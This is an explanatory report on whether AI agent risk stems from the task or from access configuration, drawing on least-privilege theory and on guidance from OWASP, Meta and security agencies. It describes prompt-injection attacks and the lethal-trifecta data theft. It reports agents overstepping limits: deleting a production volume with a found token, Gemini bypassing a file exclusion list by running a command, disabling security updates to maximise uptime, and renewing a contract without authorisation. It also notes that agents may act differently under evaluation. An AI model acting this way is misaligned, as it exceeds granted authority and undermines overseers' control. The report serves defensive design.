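# Is AI Agent Risk a Property of the Task or of the Access Configuration?

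## What task hazard, access and risk mean

An AI agent is a program in which a language model chooses actions, carries them out through other software and acts on the results. Companies use agents to repair code, run servers, answer customers and handle files, and agents doing this work have deleted databases and leaked private data. People tend to explain such accidents by either the task or the access configuration. The task is what someone asked the agent to achieve. The access configuration is everything the deployer (the person or organisation that puts the agent to work) sets to limit what the agent can reach.

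Suppose engineers at two companies each ask an agent to fix a service that has stopped connecting to its database. The service runs in a test environment, a copy of the product that no customer uses. The first company's agent has a credential that works only in the test environment, while the second company's agent has one that works on everything the company runs. The model and the request are identical. If the model wrongly concludes that deleting a storage volume will fix the fault and picks the volume carelessly, the first company loses some test data, but the second could lose its customers' records from the live product.

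Abdelwahab, in *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that*, describes a 2026 incident involving a customer of the hosting company Railway. The customer's agent found an access token on the user's machine and used it to delete a production volume, though nobody had told it to delete a database. Railway offers tokens limited to a single workspace, project or environment, but this token covered the whole account. Railway later recovered the data.

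### The parts of an agent

A language model on its own only produces text. It becomes an agent when a program lets it call tools in a loop, as *Systems Security Foundations for Agentic Computing* (Christodorescu, Fernandes and colleagues, 2025) describes. A person writes a request in ordinary language. The model writes a tool call, which names a tool and the values to pass to it. The program runs the call and adds the result to the text the model reads next. This repeats until the model gives a final answer. For example, an agent asked to find mentions of an event in recent email and save a summary might call one tool to search the email, another to fetch messages and a third to write the file.

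Many tools work on outside services, which require proof of authority. This proof is called a credential, and it is usually a long string of characters that works like a password. The service checks the credential but has no information about the reason for the request. Railway's interface treated the agent's deletion as it would have treated one from an automated deployment script.

Deployers can limit an agent's reach in several ways. IMDA's *Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI* (2026), a guide from Singapore's Infocomm Media Development Authority, separates tools that run only in a sandbox (an isolated environment meant to keep the agent's actions from affecting anything outside it) from tools that affect the organisation's own systems and tools that affect other people's. It also separates permission to read from permission to write. An agent whose main tool is a whole computer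 and browser can do nearly anything a person could do at the same screen. Deployers can also add an approval step, which holds an action back until a person agrees to it. They can require approval for every action or only for critical ones, such as deleting a database, or they can audit actions afterwards instead.

IMDA treats human involvement as part of an agent's "autonomy", separate from the range of actions its tools allow. In this report, approval steps are part of the access configuration, along with credentials, permissions, tools, network access and the sandbox, because the deployer sets all of them and any of them can stop an action from taking effect.

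### Hazard and risk

Safety engineers distinguish between hazard and risk, which ordinary speech often treats as the same thing. The IEC, the international standards body for electrical technology, defines a hazard as a "potential source of harm". The entry for *risk* (2013) in Electropedia, its online dictionary, defines risk as the combination of how probable the harm is and how severe. *On The Quantitative Definition of Risk* (Kaplan and Garrick, 1981) illustrates the difference with the ocean, which is a hazard. Someone who crosses it in a rowboat runs a great risk, while someone who crosses it on the liner Queen Elizabeth runs a small one, because the liner provides more safeguards against the same hazard. Adding safeguards can make the risk as small as one likes, but never zero.

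Kaplan and Garrick also define hazard and risk formally. The hazard is the list of all pairs $(s_i, x_i)$, where $s_i$ is a scenario in which something goes wrong and $x_i$ is the damage it would do. The risk is the same list with the probability $p_i$ of each scenario added, which makes each entry a triplet $(s_i, p_i, x_i)$.

OPSS, the British product safety regulator, counts products, infrastructure and activities as possible hazards, so both a task such as paying suppliers and a powerful credential stored on a disk can be hazards. That leaves open whether the danger of an agent lies in its task or its access. To separate the two, this report uses *task hazard* to mean the harm a task can cause even when the agent has only the access the task needs. The repair job in the test environment has a low task hazard. Paying suppliers has a higher one, because an agent permitted only to pay suppliers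 can still pay the wrong supplier.

### Expected loss as a sum over reachable actions

The simplest way to turn a list of scenarios into a number is to multiply each probability by its damage and add up the results. The idea is old: *Definitions and Terminology*, a text on system safety, traces it to a Royal Society paper by De Moivre from 1711. For an agent, the scenarios are the actions it can reach:

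$$\mathbb{E}[L] = \sum_{a \,\in\, R(C)} P(a \mid T, M, E, C)\;\cdot\;\ell(a \mid S, V)$$

$C$ is the access configuration, and $R(C)$ is the set of actions the agent can take under it. $P$ is the probability that the agent carries out action $a$, given the task $T$, the model $M$, the environment $E$ (including any text the agent reads) and the access configuration. The loss $\ell$ depends on the state $S$ of the system when the agent acts and on the means of recovery $V$.

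The sum holds even if the actions depend on one another, because expected values always add. *CASEL* (2026), a method for deciding when an agent should go ahead with a tool call, scores each call as failure probability times consequence and adds the scores for the same reason. However, $\ell$ must count only the extra loss an action causes after everything that came before it. For example, reading a private file may harm nobody until the agent emails it to a stranger, so $\ell$ counts the loss under the email.

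Access determines which terms are in the sum. If no credential, tool or network route leads to the production volume, the sum has no term for deleting it, however badly the model reasons. Access plays roughly the same role for an agent as exposure does in flood risk. TU Delft's textbook chapter *Definition of Risk* uses "exposure" for the people and property inside the hazard zone.

The task affects how likely an agent is to take each action. It makes some actions necessary. An agent that pays suppliers must send payments, so the probability of a payment is one if the job gets done. The task makes other actions likely without requiring them. For example, an agent fixing a broken database connection is more likely to delete something and start again than an agent translating a memo.

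Access also affects the probability of harm. In IMDA's tables of risk factors, task complexity and autonomy raise the likelihood of harm, while access to sensitive data and the reversibility of actions affect its impact. Access to external systems appears in both tables. An agent that can reach the open web can do damage there, and it can also pick up hostile instructions that make damage more likely elsewhere.

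Recovery changes the loss. *AURA-Eval* (2026), a framework for testing how agents act under risk, separates what an action directly does, such as transferring 500 dollars or 500,000, from the conditions around it, among them whether anyone can undo it. Nagaraj and Lee (2026), in *Agentic AI Systems and Financial Stability*, put that condition into a formula. Writing from within the Federal Reserve System but in their own names, they adapt the way banks estimate loan losses and multiply the magnitude of a harm by $1-\psi$, where $\psi$ is the probability of detecting the harm in time multiplied by the probability of repairing it once detected. A backup that nobody thinks to use before it expires therefore counts for little. (How far an action can be undone, and by whom, is a subject of its own.)

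An example with invented numbers illustrates how task hazard, access and risk are related. Suppose the repair agent needlessly deletes a test volume once in 100 runs, at a cost of 200 dollars in lost work. With the test-only credential, its expected loss is 2 dollars a run. Suppose that with the company-wide credential it also deletes a production volume once in 1,000 runs, at a cost of 500,000 dollars. That adds 500 dollars a run to the expected loss. If the hosting company keeps deleted volumes for two days, so that the mistake causes only an outage costing 5,000 dollars, the added loss falls to 5 dollars a run. Now suppose the agent's task is instead to retire an old production database, and it has permission to delete only that volume. If someone needs the data after one in 200 runs, no copy exists, and the loss again costs 500,000 dollars, the expected loss is 2,500 dollars a run. Restricting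 permissions further cannot lower this loss, because the agent needs permission to delete that volume to do the job.

Multiplying separate averages for each factor underestimates the expected loss when one event makes all the factors worse at once. Nagaraj and Lee simulated a customer-service agent that takes up to 12 consequential steps per session, with an attacker active in 3% of sessions. In an ordinary session, the chance of a financially harmful action is 0.4% per step, which compounds to about 5% over the session. Under attack, it is 18% per step, or about 91% over the session. An attack also cuts recoverability from 0.85 to 0.25 and multiplies the scope of effect by 2.5. The true expected financial loss was $1,775 per session, while the product of the averages was $838. The parameters are illustrative, so this twofold gap is not an estimate for real deployments.

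Kaplan and Garrick's more basic objection to expected loss was that it treats a rare catastrophe and a frequent nuisance as equal whenever probability times damage is the same for both. They preferred to keep the whole curve of damages and probabilities. For a company that one bad deletion could ruin, they are clearly right. Expected loss is still useful for seeing where the task, the access and the means of recovery enter the calculation.

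### Needed and excess access

*Needed access* is the smallest set of permissions with which the agent can complete the task. *Excess access* is whatever the agent can reach beyond that. If $N$ is the set of actions that needed access makes available, the sum splits in two:

$$\mathbb{E}[L] = \sum_{a \,\in\, N} P(a)\,\ell(a) \;+ \sum_{a \,\in\, R(C)\setminus N} P(a)\,\ell(a)$$

Task hazard lies in the sum over $N$. The other sum holds the losses that the deployer could remove and still leave the agent able to finish its work. Under least privilege, an old rule of computer security, a program should hold only the permissions its job requires, so a deployer who follows the rule removes all the losses in this other sum.

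Whether an agent has excess access depends on its task, so it can't be determined from a credential alone. Christodorescu and colleagues give the example of a browser agent told to comment on issue 745 in GitLab, a site where programmers track their work. The agent needs only to open that issue and write in its comment box. If the user then asks for a summary of the same issue, the permission to write becomes excess, even though no setting has changed. *SkillScope* (2026), a study of add-on skills for agents, defines over-privilege relative to the request, so the same action can be legitimate under one request and excessive under another. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) likewise calls for giving an agent the minimum access its current task and context require, and adjusting that access as the task evolves.

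The "smallest" grant for a task is not always unique. *Incomparable Minima in Agent Tool Authorization* (Xu, 2026) treats a task as a set of operations and a grant as a set of permissions. A grant's footprint is every operation it allows. A grant is sufficient if its footprint covers the task, and minimal if no other sufficient grant has a footprint that fits strictly inside its own. Xu used Microsoft's and Google's published permission tables to check whether tasks have exactly one minimal grant. About 30% of the tasks on Microsoft Graph, the interface to Microsoft's office and directory services, had several, none of which contained another. On Google's interfaces, 3.2% did. Xu built the tasks from the vendors' own groupings of operations, so these rates describe the permission tables and may not match what working agents encounter.

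In one of Xu's cases, the task is to read the metadata of a project in BigQuery, Google's data warehouse, and two different grants are minimal. One allows 286 operations across 10 services, including some that change BigQuery data. The other is Google's read-only credential, but it allows 565 operations across 27 services. Which grant counts as smaller depends on whether the deployer worries more about leaks or about damage. Both include hundreds of operations that the task never uses, and the deployer cannot remove them because the vendor offers no finer permission. Needed access is therefore always relative to the permissions on offer, and where several grants are minimal, someone has to choose one before the excess can be measured.

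### Cause, prediction and remedy

Arguments about task and access often go wrong because the two sides are answering different questions. One question is what caused a particular incident. Another is which features predict that a deployment will have incidents. A third is what a deployer can best change, which depends on how much a change would lower the expected loss and how much the change would cost.

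Schooling and Jones (2018), in *Clarifying questions about "risk factors"*, blame the same confusion in epidemiology on the phrase "risk factor", which covers both things that predict a disease and things that cause it. Yellow fingers predict lung cancer because smoking causes both, but cleaning the fingers would not prevent the cancer. The cholesterol carried by high-density lipoprotein predicts heart disease well enough to be included in a standard risk score. Drug companies spent years on a class of medicines that acted on this cholesterol, but the drugs failed, and later research identified it as a predictor rather than a cause.

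Suppose database maintenance were the agent task with the most incidents. The work might be hazardous, or the agents that do it might have more privileged credentials than other agents. Deployers grant access to suit the task, so task and access are correlated, and comparing deployments will tend to confuse their effects unless someone varies them separately.

The opposite error is to dismiss a cause because it predicts nothing. Schooling and Jones point out that a factor shared by everyone in a community rarely shows up as raising risk, because there is nobody without it to compare. Excess access may be like this. *Towards Elastic Least Privilege for Agent Planning* (2026) cites a finding that 99.8% of 447,000 workflows on the code-hosting site GitHub had more privilege than they needed. These workflows are automated scripts, mostly older in design than agents. If agent deployments are similar,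 knowing that one has excess access hardly helps predict whether it will have an incident, even if removing that access would prevent many incidents. The amount or kind of excess access might still help.

The best remedy also depends on how hard each factor is to change, so it may not target the factor that best predicts harm. A company whose database needs maintenance usually cannot drop the task, even if it is dangerous, without losing the benefit, but replacing a company-wide credential with a narrow one may take only an afternoon. The agent that retires old databases has no excess access to remove, so the deployer has to keep a copy of the data, add an approval step or give the job to a person.

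In the Railway case, the deletion required a model that chose to delete, a token that allowed it and an interface that carried it out at once, so each could be called a cause. On 1 May, Railway's *Undoable volume deletes* (2026) announced that volumes deleted through the programming interface now stay recoverable for 48 hours, as those deleted through the dashboard already did. This remedy reduces the potential loss from a deletion, but an agent with the same token is as likely as before to call for one. One incident is not enough to estimate that likelihood, because nobody has counted the agents that held such a token and deleted nothing.

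## The case for locating risk in the access configuration

Nobody knows how likely the Railway customer's agent was to delete that volume. People who locate an agent's risk in its access configuration argue that deployers cannot predict everything an agent will do, but can decide beforehand what it will be able to do. Computer scientists developed this argument for ordinary programs in the 1970s and 1980s, and much of today's guidance on agents applies it with few changes.

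### Least privilege

In *The Protection of Information in Computer Systems*, Saltzer and Schroeder (1975) proposed eight design principles for systems that protect stored information. They began by acknowledging that even systems designed with security as an important goal contained flaws that let users get around the restrictions, and that nobody had a complete method for building a large system without such flaws.

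One of the eight principles was least privilege, which applied to users as well as programs. Its main purpose is to limit the damage from an accident or error. For example, a program that prints payslips has to read the salary file but never has to change it. If it has permission to write to the file anyway, a bug could corrupt everyone's salary. With read-only permission, the same bug is just as likely, but it would only produce some wrong payslips.

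Saltzer and Schroeder also expected least privilege to make misuse of privileges less likely, because fewer privileged programs would interact. Anyone investigating a misuse would have fewer programs to audit.

Two of their other principles recur in guidance on agents. "Fail-safe defaults" means that a system allows only what is on a list of permitted actions. If the list is wrong, a legitimate request usually fails and someone notices. An error in a list of forbidden actions can go unnoticed for years, because everything still works. "Complete mediation" means that the system checks that every access to every object is authorized.

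### The confused deputy

*The Confused Deputy* (Hardy, 1988) tells a "nearly true" story about Tymshare, a company that sold time on shared computers. Customers could run a compiler and name a file to receive its debugging output. The compiler also collected statistics on how people used the programming language and stored them in its own directory, so Tymshare gave it permission to write files there. The company's billing records were in the same directory. One user learned the name of the billing file and gave it to the compiler as the destination for the debugging output. Because the compiler had permission to write in that directory, the operating system let it overwrite the billing records.

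Hardy found no fault in the code that wrote the output. It was correct when its programmers wrote it, and it became wrong when Tymshare added the permission. The compiler held authority from both the user who ran it and the company that installed it, and it had no way to specify which authority to use for a particular file. Hardy therefore called it a confused deputy.

Tymshare added a way for programs to choose between their two authorities, but some programs soon needed more than two. Hardy preferred capabilities, unforgeable tokens that both identify a file and authorise its use. The user would give the compiler a capability for the output file, and a user with no right to the billing file would have no capability for that file to give.

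AI agents are open to the same confusion, because they act with a deployer's credentials on text from many people. *Careful adoption of agentic AI services*, which the Australian Signals Directorate and five other cyber-security agencies from the Five Eyes countries released in May 2026, gives a hypothetical example. An organisation gives an agent that installs software patches broad permission to write to the file system. An insider from outside the privileged IT group asks it to apply a patch and clean up the firewall logs. The agent applies the patch and deletes the logs.

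### The argument

The modern argument has four steps:

1. Nobody can fully predict an agent's behaviour.
2. The access configuration limits the harm the agent can do, however it behaves.
3. The deployer can inspect and change the access configuration before the agent starts work.
4. Deployers should therefore assess and control the risk there.

Much of the support for the claim about unpredictability comes from how developers build models. Christodorescu and colleagues point out that training a model never to take some action works only with a certain probability, which depends on what the model reads. Nobody can prove that a language model will always enforce a policy, and one that refuses 99% of unauthorised requests leaves 1% for an attacker to exploit. The Australian Signals Directorate and its partners add that an agent may respond differently to identical prompts, and that agents sometimes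 find shortcuts their developers did not anticipate. For example, an agent told to maximise a system's uptime might turn off security updates to avoid restarts.

The claim that access limits harm can be put more exactly. Let a run $\rho$ be any sequence of actions that the agent could take under access configuration $C$, and let $\Lambda(\rho)$ be the total loss from that run, with the state of the system and the means of recovery held fixed. The cap on harm is the loss from the worst possible run:

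$$B(C) = \max_{\rho \,\in\, \mathrm{runs}(C)} \Lambda(\rho)$$

An average cannot exceed the largest value in it, so $\mathbb{E}[L] \le B(C)$ for every model, task and prompt. Removing a permission can only shrink the set of possible runs, so $B(C)$ either falls or stays the same. A deployer can rely on both facts without knowing how likely any run is.

OpenAI's *Agent security in the enterprise* (2026) has a similar concept, the "maximum completed effect", which is the most consequential outcome an agent can produce before someone or something else has to make an independent decision. OpenAI's example is an agent that summarises customer cases and drafts replies. Requiring a person to approve each reply limits what the agent can send, but the agent has still read sensitive records, and those records could still leave by another permitted route.

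The cap is reliable only if the list of possible runs is complete. The Railway customer's agent found its token on the user's machine, so a list of the credentials someone had deliberately given it would probably have missed that token. The cap also fails if the agent can extend its own permissions, which the Five Eyes agencies tell developers to prohibit.

Access is easier to inspect than behaviour. Before launch, a deployer can list an agent's credentials, roles and tools and remove some of them. Tests of behaviour are less dependable because, according to the Five Eyes agencies, their results can change with small changes in meaning, and agents may act differently during evaluation.

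Microsoft guidance published in July 2026 shows how inspection can still go wrong. A team gives an agent a broad "Reader" role because its first job only involves reading. Later the team wants the agent to fix the problems it finds, so it grants write access, usually more than the job needs, and nobody redesigns the role. Microsoft also describes an agent connected to email, files, a ticketing system and a code repository. Each connection looks low-risk when reviewed alone, but together they let the agent combine data and take actions that nobody approved as a whole. A deployer therefore has to review the agent's total access, and do so again whenever the work changes.

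### How current guidance applies the argument

OWASP, an open community of security practitioners, publishes a ranked list of the main risks in applications built on language models. One entry, *LLM06:2025 Excessive Agency*, covers the harm an application can do when its model produces a bad output, "regardless of what is causing the LLM to malfunction". The model might have made something up, or an attacker might have manipulated it. OWASP treats these as triggers and identifies the root cause as what the developer granted. The developer might have granted excessive functionality, such as a tool for reading documents that can also delete them; excessive permissions, such as a database login that can change records when the agent only has to read them; or excessive autonomy, such as letting an agent delete a user's files without asking for confirmation.

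OWASP's main example is an assistant that summarises a user's incoming email. Its developer chose a plugin that can send messages as well as read them. An attacker sends an email with hidden instructions that make the assistant search the inbox for sensitive information and forward it to the attacker. OWASP lists several ways to prevent this, none of which requires a better model: using a plugin that can only read, logging in to the mail service with read-only permission, or making the user press "send". OWASP also tells developers to have the mail server or database authorise each request, because the model can also be wrong about what it is allowed to do.

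Excessive agency moved up to third place in the 2026 list, which OWASP (2026) says is based partly on thousands of real incidents. Steve Wilson, the list's founder, said security must now involve "assuming AI will sometimes fail or be fooled" and enforcing controls on what the systems can access, decide and do.

Microsoft turns the same idea into a procedure. Each agent gets its own identity and a named human owner. Its roles match small units of work, such as creating a draft ticket, and it can call only the tools on an approved list. If a job needs more privilege, the agent gets it only for the duration of that job. Microsoft warns against relying on prompts, or on the belief that "the agent will only do X", instead of a hard authorisation boundary.

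The Five Eyes agencies state this view most strongly. They write that an agent's privileges "directly determine the level of risk" it can introduce, and that poor control of privileges can turn a buggy agent's impact from minor to catastrophic. They advise organisations never to give agents broad or unrestricted access, and to extend access in phases. But they also tell organisations to use agents only for low-risk, non-sensitive tasks. If privileges alone determined the risk, this restriction would be unnecessary, because an organisation could give an agent any task as long as its access was narrow. The agencies seem to hold a more moderate view, that access is the main thing to control but some tasks are too dangerous even with narrow access.

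### Limits on combinations of access

Some rules limit how an agent can combine kinds of access that are each harmless alone. These rules are meant to guard against prompt injection, an attack in which someone plants instructions in a web page, email or document and the model follows them as if they came from the user.

In *The lethal trifecta for AI agents*, the programmer Simon Willison (2025) describes three kinds of access that together let an attacker easily trick an agent into stealing data: access to private data, exposure to content an attacker could have written, and a way to send information out. Removing any one of them prevents the theft, because the agent then has no private data to steal, the attacker has no way to instruct it, or the data has no way out. Vendors sell filters that they say catch 95% of such attacks, but Willison considers that a failing grade in security because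 attackers can keep rewording their instructions. He advises users to avoid the combination entirely.

Meta's *Agents Rule of Two* (2025) develops this into a design rule. Until models can reliably detect and refuse prompt injection, an agent should do at most two of the following in a session: (A) process untrustworthy inputs, (B) have access to sensitive systems or private data, and (C) change the state of a system or communicate externally. Meta applies the rule to a hypothetical Email-Bot that reads a user's inbox and sends replies. The developer could remove A by letting the bot read mail only from trusted senders, B by running it in a test environment without real data, or C by limiting its replies to trusted recipients or having a person check each draft.

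Meta's C is wider than Willison's condition because it covers actions such as deleting files as well as sending data out. Willison (2025) points out in *New prompt injection papers* that Meta's diagram still marked the combination of A and C as safe, although an agent that reads hostile text and can change things may do harm without any private data. One of Meta's examples is a research assistant that fills in forms on arbitrary websites, and a hostile page could presumably make it submit false ones.

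The rule also does not protect against agents' ordinary mistakes, as Meta acknowledges. Another of Meta's examples is a coding agent that can change production systems and reads only material from trusted authors. This agent satisfies the rule but could still delete a production database through bad reasoning. Meta also acknowledges that the rule does not protect against excessive privileges, and calls it a supplement to least privilege.

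If an agent needs all three properties, Meta requires supervision, for example by a person who approves its actions. Approval is a much weaker limit than a missing permission because it depends on the person paying attention. Willison's *30 posts tagged “lethal-trifecta”* describes a test with 1,053 paid testers that Anthropic published in 2026. Partway through each session, the experimenters replaced one permission request with a clearly dangerous command, and only 13.6% of the testers refused it.

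Technical limits can also be bypassed. Google's coding tool Antigravity refused by default to open files on a project's exclusion list, but its model, Gemini, found a way to read such a file by running a command. OpenAI's Lockdown Mode for ChatGPT, which became available in June 2026, is closer to what Willison wants. It restricts outgoing network requests using fixed rules rather than a model's judgment. Injected instructions can still reach ChatGPT and distort its answers, but they have fewer ways to get data out.

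### A cap on harm is not a probability of harm

Critics can object that a cap doesn't measure how often harm will happen. In the invented example of the database agents, the repair agent with a company-wide credential and the agent that retires old databases could each destroy a production volume worth 500,000 dollars. If that is the worst either can do, they have the same cap, and someone who looked only at the cap would treat them as equally risky, even though the retirement agent's expected loss was about five times the repair agent's.

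Defenders can reply that access also affects probability, since Saltzer and Schroeder wrote that improper uses of privilege would become rarer. The reply is correct, but it does not establish how likely an agent is to take the actions still available to it, including every action the task requires.

A better reply is that an attacker can keep trying until something works, so a low average failure rate is little reassurance and it makes sense to plan for the worst run. This reasoning doesn't extend to accidents, because an agent that misreads an instruction once in a million runs doesn't do so more often when more is at stake. The probability of an accident therefore matters a great deal, and a deployer who ignores it may spend effort on an unlikely catastrophe while smaller, more frequent losses continue.

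Models have also become much harder to fool. Willison describes an evaluation that Anthropic commissioned from Trajectory Labs. Trajectory Labs tested Claude models on 72 prompt-injection scenarios that Anthropic had not seen. The models ran in "auto mode", in which Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, screens actions automatically instead of asking the user about each one. None of the 720 attempts succeeded. If the attempts were independent, the true success rate could be as high as about 0.4%, at 95% confidence. If attempts at the same scenario tend to succeed or fail together, the sample size is closer to 72, and the limit is about 4%. Neither figure covers an attacker who studies the defence and adapts.

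Willison welcomed the result but wanted more independent confirmation, and he doubted that auto mode could stop a malicious software package installed as what looked like a normal step in running tests. Auto mode would also have missed 11% of the dangerous commands in the test with human reviewers. He concluded that he should work harder on running agents without access to data or tools that could cause harm. That is reasonable for anyone who could not survive the worst run. But a company choosing between two deployments with similar access would need to compare their probabilities of harm, which the cap does not provide.

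### When excess access explains an incident

The other objection is that blaming access is trivial. An agent can only do what its access allows, so its access allowed every harmful action it takes, as well as every useful one. The Five Eyes agencies write that the patching agent deleted the logs because its permissions allowed it, and Amazon attributes a disruption involving its coding agent Kiro to misconfigured access controls. Explanations like these may fit every possible incident.

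To avoid this, the explanation has to be able to fail. The distinction between needed and excess access provides a test: did the harmful action lie outside the needed access? With $R(C)$ for the reachable actions and $N$ for those within needed access, as before, excess access explains a harmful action $a^*$ only if

$$a^* \in R(C) \setminus N$$

If $a^*$ is in $N$, the deployer had no spare permission to remove, and the explanation must be something else, such as the hazard of the task, the model's error or the lack of a backup.

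The test is useful only if the investigator works out the needed access without hindsight. If an agent pays the wrong supplier, the access it needed was the smallest permission on offer that would have let it pay whichever suppliers turned out to be owed money. If the investigator said instead that the agent never needed to make that particular payment, every mistake would count as excess access and the explanation would be trivial again. The task must also be one that the person asking was entitled to set. The insider's request included cleaning up the logs, so if any request counted as a task, the agent would have needed to delete them. The organisation had authorised the agent to install patches, which didn't require deleting firewall logs.

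OWASP's email assistant is a clear case of excess access. Summarising mail never requires sending any, so read-only permission would have stopped the leak without hindering the task. In August 2026 the Australian Signals Directorate (2026) discussed a news report of a real case, in which an AI assistant booking gym classes removed another customer from a waiting list and could not reverse it. Booking one's own class does not require power over other people's places, so this also looks like excess access. However, the booking system's operator was probably better placed than the user to remove that power.

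Hardy's compiler is a less simple case. It needed to write to its statistics file but had permission to write to the whole directory, so the loss of the billing records passes the test. Under least privilege, Tymshare would have limited the permission to the statistics file, which would have protected the billing records. The confused deputy problem would have remained, because a user could still have named the statistics file for the debugging output, and the compiler would have overwritten its own statistics using access it needed. Hardy warned anyone attempting a solution without capabilities that the statistics file needed protection too.

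The test can also contradict the guidance. In another of the Five Eyes agencies' scenarios, an attacker takes over a procurement agent through a compromised tool, changes contracts and approves payments. The agencies blame the agent's excessive privileges. That may be right about the contracts, if the agent only needed to read them. But the agent's job was to approve purchases, and if that included approving payments, the attacker could have approved fraudulent ones even if the agent had only the access it needed.

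Whether access is needed or excess sometimes depends on how finely the available permissions divide actions. OpenAI imagines an invoice-processing agent that notices a subscription to a document-signing service is about to lapse and tries to renew it so that its work can continue. The vendor and amount are within the agent's limits, but nobody authorised it to enter into a new contract. If the payment system offers only a general permission to pay approved vendors, the renewal falls within needed access. If the system can separate paying an existing invoice from making a new commitment, as OpenAI recommends, permission to renew is excess. The test does not settle whether deployers can, in practice, fit permissions this closely to tasks before the work begins.

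Meta's Email-Bot is the hardest case for the access view. Its task is to read mail from anyone, consult the user's private inbox and reply. A hostile message could cause it to put private information in its reply. Allowing replies only to people who have written to the user would not help, since the attacker is one of them. The task needs every permission involved in the leak, so there is no excess access to remove. The deployer can still have a person check each reply or stop the bot from reading strangers' mail, but either change gives up part of what the user wanted the bot to do.

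## The case for locating risk in the task

Meta's Email-Bot had only the permissions its task required, but it could still leak private data. People who locate an agent's risk in its task argue that such cases are common, because many of the jobs that companies most want to hand over need dangerous access. They argue that even a deployer who follows least privilege perfectly still faces some risk, which only the task can explain.

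### What least privilege leaves behind

Once a deployer has removed all excess access, the expected loss comes only from $N$, the set of actions within needed access. This remainder can be large because the deployer grants permissions before the agent starts, when nobody knows which actions will turn out to be right. Let $\theta$ stand for the facts of a particular run, such as which invoices are due, and let $A^*(\theta)$ be the actions a competent person would take given those facts. Needed access has to cover every case that might come up:

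$$N \supseteq \bigcup_{\theta} A^*(\theta)$$

In any one run, the right actions are a small part of $N$, and the agent's job is to identify them. If a fixed rule could always pick the right action, the company would not need an agent.

*AI Agents Under EU Law* (Nannini, Smith et al., 2026) cites a survey of attacks on agents, including some in which the agent does harm using only permissions it legitimately holds. The survey found that current defences do not prevent this. The paper proposes to close the gap by enforcing permissions outside the model, which would stop an agent from exceeding them. It also proposes a separate authorisation for each tool call, but that helps prevent harm within those permissions only if whoever or whatever authorises a payment, for example, can tell whether it is right.

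Here are three ordinary tasks, with the access each one needs and the worst that could happen within it.

| Task | Needed access | Worst harm within it |
|---|---|---|
| Pay suppliers | Read invoices and purchase orders; pay any approved supplier, up to the largest sum that might be due | The whole payment budget goes to the wrong accounts |
| Migrate a live database | Read every record; write to the new database; alter or remove the old tables; switch the product over | Every record is lost or wrong, and no customer can use the product |
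| Reply to outside email | Read messages from strangers; look up the records that answers depend on; send mail to outside addresses | Any record the agent can look up reaches an attacker, or the agent makes promises the company never approved |

Suppose a company has 400 approved suppliers, never owes any of them more than 200,000 dollars at once, and pays out up to a million dollars a week. The tightest permission based on those facts would allow payments only to those 400 accounts, capped at 200,000 dollars each and a million dollars a week. The agent could still send the whole million to the wrong suppliers in five transfers. The company could also require every payment to match a purchase order, but someone has to decide whether an invoice matches when the quantities differ slightly, and whether a supplier's new bank details are genuine. If the company leaves those decisions to the agent,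 the access the agent needs for its task is again enough to cause the harm.

A migration leaves less room for such limits, because the task covers every record and the agent needs permission to access them all. The worst outcome may be harder to notice than a crash. If the agent converts dates or currencies wrongly, the new database may work well enough that nobody notices the error until the last good backup has expired.

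An agent that answers customers by email has to be able to write almost any sentence, and no mail server can permit only true ones. The agent could offer a customer a refund the company does not give while using only the access its task requires.

### What makes a task hazardous

The migration is hazardous mainly because of its scope of effect, meaning how many people, systems or records one action can change. Suppose an agent makes 10,000 payments averaging 2,000 dollars and gets one in 1,000 wrong. It will misdirect about 20,000 dollars. A migration with a one-in-1,000 chance of destroying a database worth 20 million dollars has the same expected loss. But the payment errors happen one at a time, so the company can stop the agent after the first complaint. The migration can destroy the whole database in one step, with no earlier error to warn the company.

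Irreversible steps make any error worse. Nannini and colleagues list sending email to third parties, making payments, changing production databases and deploying code to live systems as examples. They argue that if the remaining risk is unacceptable, a person must be able to intervene before such actions take effect, because reviewing them afterwards is not enough. Gardhouse and Oueslati add in *The EU AI Act is Not Ready for Agents* (2026) that an agent that places orders or executes transactions may have no "safe state" to return to. A stop button would prevent further orders but would not cancel those already placed. These categories are broad, though, and whether an action can be undone also depends on its setting, as Railway's recovery of the deleted volume shows.

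The acceptable amount of error also varies by domain. IMDA contrasts an agent that executes financial transactions with one that summarises internal meetings. In some domains, people cannot agree on what counts as an error. Gardhouse and Oueslati describe an agent that allocates housing assistance while balancing speed, equity and fraud prevention, a task with no single correct output. A deployer would struggle to measure that agent's error rate before launch, however narrow its permissions.

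Some tasks, such as handling email or paying suppliers, require the agent to read text that an attacker could have written. Nannini and colleagues describe finance agents that extract data from PDF invoices, which come from outside the company. A payment agent therefore reads untrusted documents, sees private accounts and moves money. Under Meta's rule, an agent should not combine these three properties without supervision. The deployer cannot remove any of them and still have the agent do the whole job.

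The last feature is an open-ended goal. If someone asks an agent to "keep the service running", the facts $\theta$ could be almost anything, and the union of right actions has no clear boundary. The deployer then has to choose between granting broad access and interrupting the agent whenever it needs something new. A University of Pavia policy brief, CERNAI (2026), compares a coffee machine, whose few possible misuses someone could list, with a coding agent, whose possible behaviours approach "whatever is computable". If that is right, some of what looks like careless excess access results from a vague task. A defender of the access view can reply that the deployer should break up the goal, for example by letting the agent diagnose faults with read-only access and requesting each repair separately. That would often be sensible, but the deployer would be changing the task to define its access.

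### Classification by intended purpose

The European Union's AI Act, which entered into force in August 2024, classifies AI systems largely by what they are for. A system can be high-risk because it is a regulated product, or a safety component of one, that needs assessment by an outside body. It can also be high-risk because it is intended for a use listed in Annex III, which covers particular uses in eight areas: biometrics, critical infrastructure, education, employment, essential services and benefits, law enforcement, migration and border control, and justice and democratic processes.

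The European Commission's *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026) describes intended purpose as "the only relevant determinant" of whether a system falls under Annex III. Human involvement cannot change that purpose, so it does not affect the classification, apart from a limited exception for narrow or preparatory work. If several linked agents together serve a listed purpose, the Commission treats them as one system. The guidelines are not binding. Secure Privacy's *EU AI Act High-Risk Classification 2026*, a compliance vendor's guide, gives the end of 2026 as the Commission's target for adopting the final version.

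The Act defines "intended purpose" as the use the provider intends, "including the specific context and conditions of use". The provider is the company that develops the system, or has it developed, and puts it on the market under its own name. It states the purpose in its instructions, sales materials and technical documents. It must also classify the system before selling it or putting it into service, which is often before any deployer has chosen credentials or set up an approval step. This gives lawmakers a good practical reason to start with the purpose. Nannini and colleagues point out that two agents with the same underlying design can carry very different duties depending on their purpose. An agent that screens job applicants' CVs is high-risk, while one that summarises meeting notes only has to meet transparency rules.

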